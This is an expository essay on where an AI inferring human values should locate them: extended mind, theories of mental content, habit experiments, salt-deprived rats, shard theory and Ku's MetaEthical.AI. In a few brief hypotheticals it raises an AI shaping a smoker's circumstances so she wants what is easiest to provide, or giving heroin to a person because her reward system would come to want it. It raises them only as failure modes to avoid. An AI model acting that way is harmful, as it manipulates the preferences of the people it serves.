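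Adams and Aizawa think we first need an account of what makes a process cognitive. Theirs requires certain kinds of causal process and *nonderived content*, which is content that doesn't depend on convention. The words in Otto's notebook get their meaning from the conventions of English, but the patterns of firing in his brain don't get theirs from any convention. Adams and Aizawa accept that a mind could extend into the world, but think existing human minds don't.

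In his reply to Adams and Aizawa, Clark agrees that notebooks don't think. But neither does a single cell in a monkey's visual cortex, and that cell is part of a system that sees. He therefore asks only which connections make something part of a thinking system. He also imagines Martians who store pictures of the pages they have read and interpret them later. The stored words are as conventional as those in Otto's notebook, but we would probably still count the pictures as part of a Martian's memory. This seems a good answer to the demand that every part have nonderived content, though it leaves open how strong the connection has to be.

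Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the extended mind against these two criticisms. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument commits the fallacy but add the condition that the system as a whole takes responsibility for its meaningful activity. This condition suits resolutions rather well, because someone who breaks a promise to himself may feel he has to answer for it, but he would not feel this about a bus timetable in the same notebook.

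Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, offers a rival account of the same facts, *embedded cognition*, on which thinking depends heavily on tools and surroundings but takes place inside the organism. Rupert argues that the conditions on Otto's notebook lead to a dilemma. If Otto need not have accepted the information in the past, then anyone who can easily call directory enquiries and trusts the operator already believes every listed number. If he must have consciously accepted it, then the conscious part of him, which is inside his body, has a special status after all, and it becomes natural to say that he uses the notebook as a tool.

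Rupert also compares notebooks with ordinary memory. In an experiment by Samuel Bobrow and Gordon Bower, people who made up their own sentences linking pairs of words such as "cow" and "ball" later remembered the pairs better than people who read ready-made sentences. We have no reason to expect this advantage when people can look the pairs up in a notebook. One could reply that notebooks and ordinary memory are both kinds of memory in a broader sense, but Rupert doubts that so broad a category would explain much. He prefers the embedded account because it requires less revision of what we already believe. This is a strong argument about which categories psychologists should use. It matters less for finding out what Otto values, since a written resolution might express his values even if it is a poor example of memory.

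### Resolutions on paper

Clark and Chalmers write mainly about beliefs, but they suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might hold part of the customer's desires. Suppose Otto's notebook also contains resolutions not to lend his brother money and never to answer a letter while angry. Otto's twin has an identical brain, but the twin's notebook contains an instruction to lend his brother whatever he asks for.

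A model of the brain alone would attribute the same values to both men. It would include the habit of consulting the notebook and following it, but not the notebook's contents. On Rupert's account, this may be enough, because the contents are a fact about the world that the AI can look up. Both men want to keep their resolutions, and an AI that knows this can read each twin's notebook to find out what he resolved and treat him correctly.

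The two accounts differ more when someone else changes the notebook. Suppose Otto's brother crosses out the line about lending and writes the opposite, and Otto trusts the new entry. If Otto's mind includes whatever the notebook now contains, his brother has changed his values, and an AI serving his present values would hand over the money. If an entry counts only when Otto has accepted it, the forged entry isn't one of his values. Rupert's account supports the same conclusion more simply, because Otto wants to follow his own resolutions and his brother has deceived him about what they are. Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto believes an altered entry, though they suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

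The rule about angry letters raises a different problem, because it concerns how to decide. If Ku's simulations of how Otto might go on left out the notebook, the simulated Otto would deliberate without some of the standards he relies on. But Ku gives more weight to likely futures, and most of those would include the notebook because Otto always has it with him. A model of the brain alone can therefore take account of his resolutions, but only if its user supplies a realistic world around the brain, including what is written in the notebook. The same is true of someone who keeps their resolutions on a phone.

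### Formal tests for a boundary

Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, proposes a test that doesn't mention the skin:

- We list the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to someone's intelligent behaviour.
- For each form of behaviour and each group of mechanisms, we calculate how probable it is that some members of the group contribute, given that the rest do.
- We rank these probabilities and keep the groups above the natural gap between high and low values.
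- We count how often each mechanism appears in the remaining groups. Those that appear frequently, above a second gap, make up the cognitive system.

Rupert's example is obstacle avoidance, which uses three visual mechanisms and one that controls movement. These four already give 50 conditional probabilities. The mechanisms for detecting edges and for working out shape from shading nearly always contribute together, so they score well. The movement mechanism scores a little lower because people can also use it without vision, as when they cross a familiar room in the dark.

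The test reflects Rupert's view that intelligence is flexibility, which requires many mechanisms that can combine in different ways. A tool with one purpose will usually fail, because it contributes to only one kind of behaviour. But Rupert leaves open that a phone could pass if it contributed consistently to many activities, and Otto's notebook might pass for the same reason. The man's stomach probably would not, since its signals help to explain his meals and shopping but few of his other intelligent activities.

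Felipe de Brigard objected that the brain areas people use for a task often shift with age, so a test based on past contributions may include mechanisms that no longer contribute. Rupert now suggests asking what each mechanism would contribute in circumstances close to the actual ones, an approach similar to the one Chalmers took to implementation.

The test still depends on decisions we make beforehand. The heart contributes to everything a person does, so "distinctive" presumably has to exclude it, and we need a reason why its contribution isn't distinctive. The calculation also starts with a particular subject and a list of forms of intelligent behaviour. This is reasonable for psychologists, who already know whom they are studying, but it is less helpful to someone who has only a physical model and wants to find the subject in it.

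*Markov blankets* seem to require less. A blanket is a set of variables that separates an inside from an outside statistically. Once we know the state of the blanket, learning about one side tells us nothing more about the other:

P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket).

The term "Markov blanket" comes from Judea Pearl, whose causal models Ku also uses. The neuroscientist Karl Friston has used Markov blankets to describe how living things remain distinct from their surroundings. The philosopher Jakob Hohwy has used them to argue that the mind stops at the edge of the nervous system, which would exclude Otto's notebook.

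In one of Pearl's causal models, the blanket of any set of variables consists of the set's direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. For the forager's b and d together, the blanket is the sensor, the stomach and the movement. If we add the stomach to the set, the blanket becomes the sensor, the last meal and the movement. The blanket of cell b alone is the sensor, d and the movement.

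The recipe works for any set of variables, so blankets are too easy to find, as critics of their use in biology and philosophy have objected. Any boundary we draw has a blanket, including one around half of the woman's brain or around the woman and her umbrella. We could require a blanket that lasts for years, but both the skin and the surface of the brain would still qualify. Blankets also depend on how we describe a system's states. Hemmo and Shenker point out that one instrument may respond to the positions of a system's particles and another to its voltage, and a surface that separates inside from outside in one description may not do so in the other.

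Blankets are more useful for checking a boundary after we have chosen it. If we decide to model only the man's brain, we can use the recipe to find the inputs the model needs. These include his blood chemistry as well as the signals from his eyes and ears. Without them, the model would predict the wrong choice about the biscuit.

### Starting from a brain or searching for a program

Ku starts from a model in which the adult brains are already identified. This assumes that someone has decided which tissue belongs to a brain, and that whatever a person values shows up in how that tissue responds to its inputs. The gut and the notebook then count only as sources of input.

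Without this assumption, Ku's other criteria would pull the boundary in opposite directions. A description of a system doesn't have to explain the system's inputs, so we can shorten it by moving more of the causes outside the system. In the forager, this would leave only the gate and its four rows. The ambition requirement, that the algorithm account for as much as possible, would push the boundary outwards, first to the stomach and eventually perhaps to the forager's food. Fixing the boundary at the brain prevents both, but the reason for putting it there has to come from outside the criteria.

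Kosoy's PreDCA doesn't require anyone to point to a brain, but its search for running programs may find one program that takes Otto's notebook as input and another that has the notebook's contents built in. Both produce Otto's actions, but they may have different utility functions, just as the forager seemed to want different things when we counted its crossed wires as part of the program. PreDCA's rough model of human cognition would therefore have to specify whether a person's notebook is part of the person.

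## What the variables of an attributed algorithm refer to

Suppose we model only the man's brain and find a decision algorithm in which a variable x has the value 8 and y has the value 5. The algorithm picks the higher value, so we can predict that he will choose x. But an AI can't help him get x until it knows that x stands for eating the biscuit and y for saving it for his nephew. If x stood for saving it and y for eating it, the same values would mean that he was more generous.

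The *content* of a variable or internal state is what it is about. In the earlier examples we supplied the content ourselves by calling one quantity a credence in rain and another a utility for staying dry. A theory of content has to explain why a state has one content and not another. It also has to allow for error, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) stresses. For example, a state can be a belief that today is sunny only if it would be false on a cloudy day.

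### Why structure doesn't fix the labels

We might hope that a large algorithm would fix its own labels, because only one set of labels would make sense of so many connections. The *permutation problem* is that we can usually reshuffle the labels and keep all the connections. For example, we can swap "rain" and "dry" throughout the walker's decision about the umbrella:

| | Credence | Utility without umbrella | Utility with umbrella | Swapped credence | Swapped utility without | Swapped utility with |
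|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.3 | 0 | 8 | 0.7 | 10 | 8 |
| Dry | 0.7 | 10 | 8 | 0.3 | 0 | 8 |
| Expected utility | | 7 | 8 | | 7 | 8 |

On the swapped reading, she thinks rain is likely, loves getting soaked, and takes the umbrella because she would hate a dry walk without one. Her credences are coherent and she maximizes expected utility, so this reading is harder to dismiss than the one on which she picks the lowest utility.

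The same relabeling works for any number of possible states of the world. For any permutation π of the states, we can define new credences P′(w) = P(π(w)) and new utilities U′(w, a) = U(π(w), a). The expected utility of each action a stays the same, because we are adding the same terms in a different order. If she looks at the sky first, we relabel that step too, so that she takes dark clouds as a sign of a dry day. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 possible states, and the number of permutations of those states has 2,640 digits. The forager's reversed reading is the smallest example, with two states, food on the left and food on the right.

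Willard Quine and Hilary Putnam made a related point about words. Putnam argued that we can reinterpret "cat" to refer to cherries and "mat" to trees, and adjust the other words to match, so that every sentence keeps its truth value in every possible world. This would do little harm if an AI served preferences about whole situations, because the sentences describing those situations would still be true in the same circumstances. The walker's case is worse because the relabelling changes which situations she prefers.

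Max Newman's objection to Russell also applies to the proposal that a person's variables refer to whatever things in the world stand in the same pattern of relations as the variables. In logic, a relation is any set of pairs. So if x outranks y and y outranks z, the variables could refer to a teapot, a comet and a shoe, because we can list the pairs that put them in that order. We can do this with any three things, so finding a match shows only that the world contains at least three things.

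To avoid this, we need to limit which relations count. Most theories of content do so by appealing to what causes a state, what it evolved to do, or how an interpreter would make sense of its owner.

### The frog and the pellet

Philosophers often compare these theories using a frog. When something small and dark moves nearby, cells in the frog's visual system become active and the frog flicks out its tongue. In a pond it usually catches a fly this way, but it will snap just as readily at a pellet that an experimenter rolls past. Fred Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Frances Egan have defended theories that give different answers about what the cells' activity means.

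| Theory | Content of the activity | Is snapping at a pellet a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple causal theory | a fly or a pellet is there | no |
| Dretske's theory of indication | unsettled | depends on how we describe the cells' function |
| Millikan's theory | frog food is there | yes |
| Neander's theory | something small, dark and moving is there | no |
| Egan's theory | depends on what we want to explain | depends on the same thing |

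On the simple causal theory, a state means whatever causes it. Since pellets as well as flies cause the frog's activity, it means "a fly or a pellet", and the frog can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor named this the *disjunction problem*. To solve it, he proposed that pellets trigger the activity only because flies do, while flies would trigger it whether or not pellets did. But the frog can't tell the two apart, so any change to its eyes that stopped it responding to one would also stop it responding to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* describes the same difficulty with two minerals that people once couldn't distinguish.

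On Dretske's information-based account, a state indicates a fact only if, under suitable background conditions, the fact is certain given the state. A state therefore cannot indicate something false, so in 1986 he proposed that a state represents what it has the *function* of indicating. Because a state can fail to perform its function, it can misrepresent. The height of a thermometer's mercury depends on both temperature and air pressure, but its function is to indicate temperature, so it represents temperature.

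Dretske noticed that certain ocean bacteria pose a problem for his proposal. They need sediment with little oxygen, and tiny magnets inside them steer them down to it. If we hold a bar magnet above them, they swim up and die. This is an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, but not if it is to indicate local magnetic north. Dretske replied that a creature has determinate contents only if it can learn new ways of detecting the same thing. This seems to exclude innate senses, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

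In *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, Buckner sees a persistent tension between assigning determinate contents and allowing for mistakes in theories that look back to evolution or learning. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that newer theories based on information don't fully solve the problem of error either, and that they assign contents to the wrong point in the causal chain.

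Millikan bases what a state means on how the animal uses it. The frog's tongue-snapping mechanism exists because it fed the frog's ancestors, and it fed them when the visual activity coincided with food. So on her theory the activity means that frog food is there. Neander answers that a frog's eyes can't detect nutrients, so natural selection can't have favoured a sensitivity to them. It favoured a response to small, dark, moving things, because those were often nutritious. On Neander's theory a frog still makes mistakes, for instance if brain damage leads it to snap at an experimenter's hand. *How Frogs See the World* sides against Millikan, arguing that contents should fit our best scientific explanations of behaviour. Those explanations need the property of being small, dark and moving, which it says Millikan's theory leaves out.

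Neander also has an answer to the problem of distance. A frog's visual system responds to both the light on the retina and the object, but natural selection favoured the response to light as a means of responding to the object, not the other way round.

To extract an animal's values, we need to know what it wants as well as what it sees. David Papineau proposes that a desire's content is the effect that evolution or individual learning selected it for producing. A belief's content is then the condition under which actions based on it are guaranteed to satisfy the desire. On this view, a person's hunger is a desire for food because it led their ancestors to eat. But it also led them to absorb nutrients and have more children, and an AI shouldn't treat a wish for a biscuit as a wish for either. Papineau therefore picks the most immediate effect at a certain level of analysis, though critics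 dispute whether this settles the matter. He also has to explain desires that selection has never had a chance to favour, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of wanting to bury a broken phone under a magnolia tree. Papineau could say that such desires combine concepts that got their contents from simpler desires.

Donald Davidson imagined a *Swampman*, an exact physical copy of himself formed by a random collision of particles. Most theories based on past selection imply that the copy has no beliefs or desires, although Davidson's friends couldn't tell the two apart. If these theories are right, a Swampman copy of the woman would have no wishes for an AI to serve, and even a complete model of the woman's present brain would leave out the history that makes her brain states about anything.

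Nicholas Shea's *varitel semantics* allows several sources of content. The system must reliably produce an outcome from a range of inputs, and selection, learning or a contribution to survival must have stabilized this ability. The system must also have internal parts that stand in useful relations to its surroundings. The parts may correlate with outside things, or the relations among them may mirror relations among outside things, as on a map. Shea avoids Newman's problem by counting only relations that the system exploits. For the frog, the outcome to explain is getting fed, so Shea's answer is probably close to Millikan's.

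Egan thinks that a computational theory in cognitive science describes a mathematical function, and that representational content is a gloss we add for particular purposes. For example, a theory of how we see edges says that cells calculate how quickly light intensity changes across the image. Describing the result as an edge helps connect the calculation with our ability to see. Similarly, we can say that a frog detects flies when we study its diet, and dark shapes when we study its vision.

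Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, doubts that views like this are a stable alternative to dualism, naturalism and eliminativism, the view that there is no such thing as content. She thinks that when challenged they risk becoming one of the three. This is especially awkward for values, because either something about the man makes "he wants the biscuit" the right gloss, and we still need a theory of what that is, or nothing does, and what he wants depends on the AI's purposes.

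### Interpreting a stranger

Davidson's own theory starts with someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language. She can observe which sentences he accepts in which circumstances, and she assigns meanings that make most of his beliefs true in her own judgment. In the simplest cases, she takes his belief to be about whatever usually causes it.

David Lewis set out a similar problem in his 1974 paper "Radical Interpretation". We know all the physical facts about a man named Karl, and have to work out his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis's principles include treating Karl as rational and attributing to him the beliefs, and sometimes the desires, that he ought to have, allowing for his evidence and upbringing. This is a stronger form of charity than the one in Ku's list of criteria. Lewis suggested that a proof that his principles allowed two perfect solutions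 would show that we hadn't yet found all the principles.

Charity gives a fairly good answer for the frog. Wanting food is a sensible reason for snapping, and nearly everything the frog snaps at in its pond is food, so an interpreter can count the pellet as a rare mistake. The interpretation "something small, dark and moving" would make even more of the frog's beliefs true, but would make the snapping harder to understand.

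The principle about desires is risky for an AI, because someone has to decide what people ought to want. An interpreter who applies it strictly may explain away unusual tastes.

### Ku's sense data and causes

Ku's theory of content relies mostly on what happens inside the brain. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, finding the decision algorithm gives only the syntax of a person's thoughts. To add meaning, Ku starts with *sense data*, the states that the senses produce, which refer to their own occurrence. For example, a sensation of sweetness means only that this sensation is happening. More complex contents are logical and causal combinations of these, such as "this without that" or "the cause of this and that".

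Ku thinks that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that "external reference is earned". A system earns it when attributing thoughts about the cause of its sensations explains its reasoning better than attributing thoughts about the sensations alone. Her example of such reasoning is following the axioms of Pearl's causal models.

The man with the biscuit sees a brown disc and tastes sugar when he bites it. If he only associated the two, we could describe him as seeking the taste whenever the disc appears. But he also knows that covering the biscuit hides the disc without removing the sugar, and that swapping the biscuit for a photograph keeps the disc but removes the taste. The simplest explanation is that he is thinking about one thing that causes both sensations.

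Requiring a common cause also helps with the problem of distance. Light reflected from the biscuit causes him to see it but not to taste it, so the light isn't what he is thinking about. But the sister who baked the biscuit is a cause of both, so we would have to specify the nearest common cause or add more of his beliefs to the description. Newman's problem is also less serious, because causation is a particular relation that we can test by intervening, not an arbitrary list of pairs.

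The frog presumably doesn't reason about causes in this way. On Ku's account, its visual activity would then refer only to a pattern in its own senses, and the frog would not be mistaken about the pellet.

Ku distinguishes a term's reference from its *intension*, which is roughly a function that gives the term's reference in each possible world. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may refer to the same animals but differ in meaning, because in some possible worlds they refer to different ones. A term's intension depends on the brain but not its surroundings, so it can explain what a person does, whereas its reference depends on both.

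To compare people, *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* restates each person's utility function in terms of the things in the world that it refers to. Ku assumes that an oracle, or the AI's own model, has already provided a list of what the world contains. This leaves open how to divide up the same physical states, which Hemmo and Shenker say the environment doesn't determine.

### Steiner's thermostat

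Charlie Steiner objected that desires are about the real world, so the role that makes something a desire can't lie wholly inside the skull. He described a thermostat in which a metal spring opens or closes a switch as the temperature changes. We can't tell what temperature the thermostat is aiming for until we know whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. We would need to look at the connections of two identical thermostats to find out whether their goals agreed.

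He gave a similar example about people. If the first human a new superintelligence found was *wireheaded*, with a device stimulating their brain to produce pleasure, it might conclude that humans value pleasant brain states. If it first found humans in their ancestral environment, it might conclude that they value nutritious food or healthy children. The brains are much the same, and the differences are mainly outside them. The same issue arises with Otto and his twin, with a notebook in place of the heater.

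Ku replied with her distinction between intension and reference, and suggested that Steiner was relying on a causal theory of reference, which he denied.

Her distinction explains how two identical thermostats can have the same intension and refer to different rooms, but not what either of them wants. Suppose the switch closes when cold bends the spring. If the switch controls a heater, the spring straightens again, and if it controls an air conditioner, the spring bends further. Even if the thermostat refers only to its own spring, we can't say whether it wants the spring straight or bent unless we know what it expects closing the switch to do, and nothing in the thermostat represents that expectation.

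People do have such expectations. The woman has learned that an umbrella keeps her dry, and would change her mind if it stopped working. We can find this in her brain without looking at the weather, so Ku's account works better for people than for thermostats.

The wireheaded person is a harder case. Suppose an electrode has produced the taste of sugar in someone's brain for years, and they want "the cause of this taste". The actual cause is the electrode. Ku could answer that the person's concept of a biscuit includes other features, such as being something one can hold and give to a nephew, and that no electrode fits it. We could also use the brain model to see whether the person would choose the electrode if they understood what it was. This would probably distinguish someone who still wants biscuits from someone who now wants only the taste. But Ku's preference for short descriptions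 favours the simpler attribution, a desire for the sensation, unless the person's reasoning about causes is extensive enough to justify the longer one.

### Which theories exclude the reversed reading

The simple causal theory rules out the reversed reading of the forager's b = 1 as "food on the left", because food on the right causes b to be 1. It doesn't settle the meaning of d. An empty stomach causes d, so on this theory d would mean "my stomach is empty", which is a report, not a wish.

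Theories of biological function can determine what both b and d refer to. If b helped the forager's ancestors to eat by matching the side the food was on, b = 1 means that the food is on the right. If natural selection favoured d = 1 because it led them to eat, d = 1 is a desire for food. If a surgeon crosses the sensor's wires, these theories sensibly imply that the animal still wants food but is now wrong about where it is. They imply the same about a forager born with crossed wires, because its species' history hasn't changed. But they don't determine what the variables refer to in a forager that came together by accident, and we have to know the history to use them.

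Egan's view allows the reversed reading, although a biologist would have little use for that reading. Davidson's and Lewis's principles of charity rule it out in ordinary cases, and so would the stronger principle that Ku applied to people's statements. To get from b to d, we also have to assume that the animal knows which way it is going and what it will find there.

On Ku's account, the sensor state s = 1 refers to its own occurrence, and b copies it. If we read b = 1 as "the sensor is at 0", the forager contradicts its own sense data, so Ku's coherence requirement should exclude that reading. But the account also makes b a state about the sensor, because the forager doesn't reason about what causes the sensor's readings.

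The meaning of d remains open for the same reason as the thermostat's goal. We could say that the forager wants a full stomach and expects moving to the side the sensor indicates to fill it, or that it wants an empty stomach and expects the same movement to empty it. The forager has no state that records what happened after earlier movements, so nothing inside it contradicts the second description. If it remembered how its stomach felt after each movement, and that memory affected what it does, the second description would conflict with its experience.

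## Current policy or learning process as the place of values

Suppose the forager could remember how its stomach felt after each meal and learn from the memory, so that a meal that makes it ill sets d to 0 and it then walks away from food. We could say that its values are the current setting of d, or that they lie in whatever changes d, since that explains why it ever wanted food.

A person's values could lie in at least three places: her current policy, the evaluations that guide her choices by ranking outcomes, and the learning process that changes both as she gains experience.

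A smoker lights a cigarette with her morning coffee before she has thought about it, although she would like to stop. She would come to want cigarettes more and forget about stopping if she spent the next year in an office where her friends all went outside to smoke, but she would come to hate them if she spent it nursing a father with lung disease.

| Candidate | What it contains | What an AI serving it would do |
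|---|---|---|
| Present policy | she smokes with her coffee | keep the packet full |
| Present evaluations | she would rather be a non-smoker | help her to stop |
| Learning process | what she would want after a year | depends on which year we have in mind |

The third row is risky if the AI can influence how she spends the year, because it could arrange for her to want whatever is easiest to provide.

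The learning process can also differ between people who are otherwise alike. Suppose two smokers each value a cigarette at 8 and going without at 4, and someone secretly replaces their cigarettes with weak ones that give a reward of only 2. After each cigarette, a smoker moves its value V towards the reward r by a fraction a of the difference:

V_new = V + a(r − V).

If a is 0.1 for the first smoker, V falls below 4 after 11 cigarettes and she gives up. If a is 0.01 for the second, she gives up after 110. Both would make the same choice this morning and feel the same way about it. Their policies differ only if we count a long run of weak cigarettes as a single situation. Ku considers a brain's responses to all possible inputs, so on her approach the algorithm already has to fit much of the learning process. We still have to decide which of those responses express the smoker's values.

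### Habit and goal-directed choice

Psychologists have a test that separates a policy from the evaluations behind it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) traces the test to experiments by Adams and Dickinson, in which a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. While the rat is away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets less attractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by making it ill after it eats them. They then return the rat to the lever, which now delivers nothing, so that the rat can't learn anything new during the test.

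If the rat presses less than it would for a food it still likes, it must know that pressing brings pellets and take into account what pellets are now worth. Psychologists call this *goal-directed* choice. If it keeps pressing, they call the behaviour a *habit*, which the surroundings trigger regardless of whether the rat still likes the food. Rats' choices are often goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after extensive training.

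*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the test with pellets worth 1 before the poisoning and −1 afterwards. An animal that stores only a value for pressing the lever still has the old value, because it hasn't pressed since the poisoning. An animal that works out that pressing brings a pellet now worth −1 stops at once. We would infer the wrong preference from the first animal's behaviour, because its pressing reflects what it used to want.

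The effect is less reliable than this suggests, even in animals. According to *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, many studies found that actions did not become habitual even after extensive training. The effect is even harder to show in people. Tricomi and colleagues reported it in 2009 with 31 participants, who learned to press keys for two snacks when they saw certain images. Participants then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those with one day of training pressed less for that snack afterward, while those with three days kept pressing.

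De Wit and colleagues then failed five times to produce habits through extra training. In one attempt, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, with either 2 or 33 practice trials for each signal. After the experimenters disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, the students with longer training were no more likely to keep pressing that side's pedal. Two of the other attempts closely followed Tricomi's method.

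Two later teams, led by Pool and Gera, also found no overall effect of training. But most of their participants kept pressing for the unwanted snack after only one day, and both teams concluded that a day was enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that these participants still wanted the snack. The participants knew nobody would make them eat it during the test, so they might have been collecting food for later or pressing because they were bored.

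Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold and diamonds that earned money. After training, they told participants that gold would now reduce their earnings. Among 107 students, those trained for 12 blocks adjusted just as well as those trained for 2. Overall, 71 students clearly adjusted and 36 adjusted less. Those 36 also rated gold as less unpleasant after the announcement than the other students did. The correlation between adjusting and disliking gold was only 0.32. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis, but they found similar correlations in Pool's and Gera's data.

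When someone keeps pressing a key, she may be acting from a habit that no longer matches what she wants, or we may have misjudged what she wants. If she were a smoker, we would have reason to help her stop in the first case and to leave her alone in the second. With a causal model of her brain, we could simulate cigarettes becoming worthless to her and see whether she would still reach for the packet.

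In experiments that Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite, participants fell back on habits when they had to respond quickly but made goal-directed choices when they had more time. An AI might therefore give more weight to the smoker's unhurried choices. This seems sensible for cigarettes, but people also do things they value without thinking, as when a man pulls a child out of the road.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

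The lever-pressing rats had a chance to find out that the pellets had become unpleasant. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge removed this step in an experiment published in 2013. Their rats received a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth whenever one lever appeared, and sugar water whenever another appeared. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and avoid the salt lever.

Robinson and Berridge then used drugs to make the rats sodium-deficient, which they had never been before. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats went straight to it and sniffed and nibbled at it, though until then it had only come before something horrible. They had not tasted salt since becoming deficient, and none came with the lever during the test.

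Earlier experiments had supported the same conclusion. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* reports that rats short of sodium sought out a bitter or sour taste they had once experienced together with salt, even when it contained no salt and they had never tasted salt while short of sodium. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* describes the theory behind these results, which Frederick Toates put forward in the 1980s. In his theory, a learned cue combines with the animal's current bodily state to produce motivation, so a cue for food attracts an animal much more strongly when it is hungry than when it is full.

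A simple model can show how a rat might reverse its attitude without learning anything. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a program that learns from reward a *drive function*, which measures how far the body is from balance. Suppose balance is 10 units of sodium, and a mouthful of salt water adds 3. If we score each mouthful by how much closer it brings the body to balance, a rat with 10 units gets −3, because it moves from balance to 3 units above it. A rat with 5 units gets +3, because it moves from 5 units below balance to 2 below. If the rat has learned that the lever signals salt, it can apply the second score the first time it is short of sodium.

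It is hard to describe the rat's values by listing what it likes, because it hates the salt lever on Monday and wants it on Tuesday, while the rule that scores the salt stays the same. The rat probably has no concept of sodium balance, just as a person who craves crisps after a long run is thinking about crisps rather than sodium. This is a problem for saying that the rat values sodium balance throughout.

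### Reward and what it teaches

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, uses the salt experiment to support dividing the brain into two parts. The larger part, which he calls the learning subsystem, includes the cortex. It starts out with little useful content and learns during life. The smaller part, the steering subsystem, lies mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate, and it supplies the reward signals that guide the learning.

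On Byrnes's account, the learning part of the rat's brain predicts salt when the lever appears. The steering part monitors the body's sodium and responds to that prediction with a positive signal when the rat needs salt. The rat therefore finds the thought of going to the lever attractive before it has tasted anything.

This division suggests looking for a person's values either in the learned part, which would contain her concepts of her sister, her work and honesty, or in the innate circuits that made her care about such things. The second option is attractive for an AI because the innate circuits are probably simpler and more alike across people. Byrnes has studied human social instincts partly because an AI with something similar might learn to care about people.

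However, innate rewards are a poor substitute for her values. If she wants her sister to be happy, she would not take a drug that made her believe her sister was happy, even if the drug produced more reward than the truth. This distinction is central to *shard theory*, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope set out in 2022. They hold that reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, and that a person's values are the resulting dispositions, or *shards*, each of which becomes active in certain situations. A child who gets juice after reaching for a carton becomes more likely to reach for one, and gradually comes to want juice, but need not want reward.

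On this view, most people who know how rewarding heroin is have no wish to try it because they have never had the experiences that would have built the desire. A woman who took heroin for a month would probably want it afterwards, but only because the drug would have changed her values. An AI that served whatever her reward system would eventually teach her to want might conclude that it should give her the drug.

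The salt experiment shows that past reward is not the whole explanation, because nothing had rewarded the rats for approaching the salt lever. A defender of shard theory could reply that the rats had learned what the lever meant, and that an innate appetite for salt then made them approach it. This seems reasonable, but an account of a person's values then has to include how her innate drives respond to what she has learned, as well as what past reward taught her.

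Reward signals don't rule out the reversed reading either. We call a signal a reward because the brain tends to repeat whatever came before it. We could also call it a punishment in an animal that learns to repeat what hurts it, and both descriptions would predict the same learning. We would need one of the theories of content to rule out the second description.

### Ku's possible continuations

Ku looks for a person's values in how that person would revise them by their own standards. A smoker's wish for a cigarette is a first-order preference. Her wish not to be moved by cravings is higher-order, because it concerns what she should want. Ku wrote that our conscious desires and first-order views don't matter much unless the standards we use when reflecting endorse them.

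The final specification in *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* looks for the utility function the smoker would reach by deciding better, her *rational utility function*. It simulates all the ways she could go on, which Ku calls continuations, and combines their utility functions with a social welfare function. Economists use such functions to combine the preferences of different people, whereas Ku is combining different possible futures of one person. Three weights determine how much each future counts:

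- Optimality is how well the continuation's decisions about what to value satisfy her higher-order preferences.
- *Agential identity* is how far those preferences, and not distortions, produced the changes in her values.
- Likelihood is how probable the continuation is.

Suppose the smoker has only three continuations, with invented weights that we multiply together.

| Continuation | Optimality | Identity | Likelihood | Product | Share |
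|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks it over and wants to stop | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.243 | 68% |
| She never thinks about it and still wants to smoke | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.108 | 30% |
| A sect convinces her that smoking is sacred | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 1% |

The first continuation has most of the weight, so the AI would help her to stop. If we left out optimality, the second would have 66% of the weight, because she will probably carry on. If we left out agential identity, the sect's weight would rise to 11%. Ku explained that simulating so many continuations could lead far from the original person, and that agential identity keeps the result from describing someone else.

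Identity in this sense can survive a complete change of outlook if her own standards produced the change, but even a small change due to chance reduces it. It isn't always clear which causes count. Suppose the smoker stops, and after a year the craving fades because her brain has adjusted to life without nicotine. This sounds like a distortion, since it is an ordinary effect of learning and chemistry, but it is also what she hoped for when she decided to stop. We would have to decide whether her standards govern a change that she caused on purpose, but by means that have nothing to do with reasoning.

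One commenter on *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* asked how the method compares with a 2012 proposal by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, which defines an AI's goal by what a simulated person would decide after long thought. Ku replied that simulating the whole person includes that person's biases, and that the simulated person might gradually go mad or become someone else. Ku's continuations are also simulations of a whole brain, so they carry the same risks. The advantage of her method is that its weights are meant to discount the simulations that go wrong.

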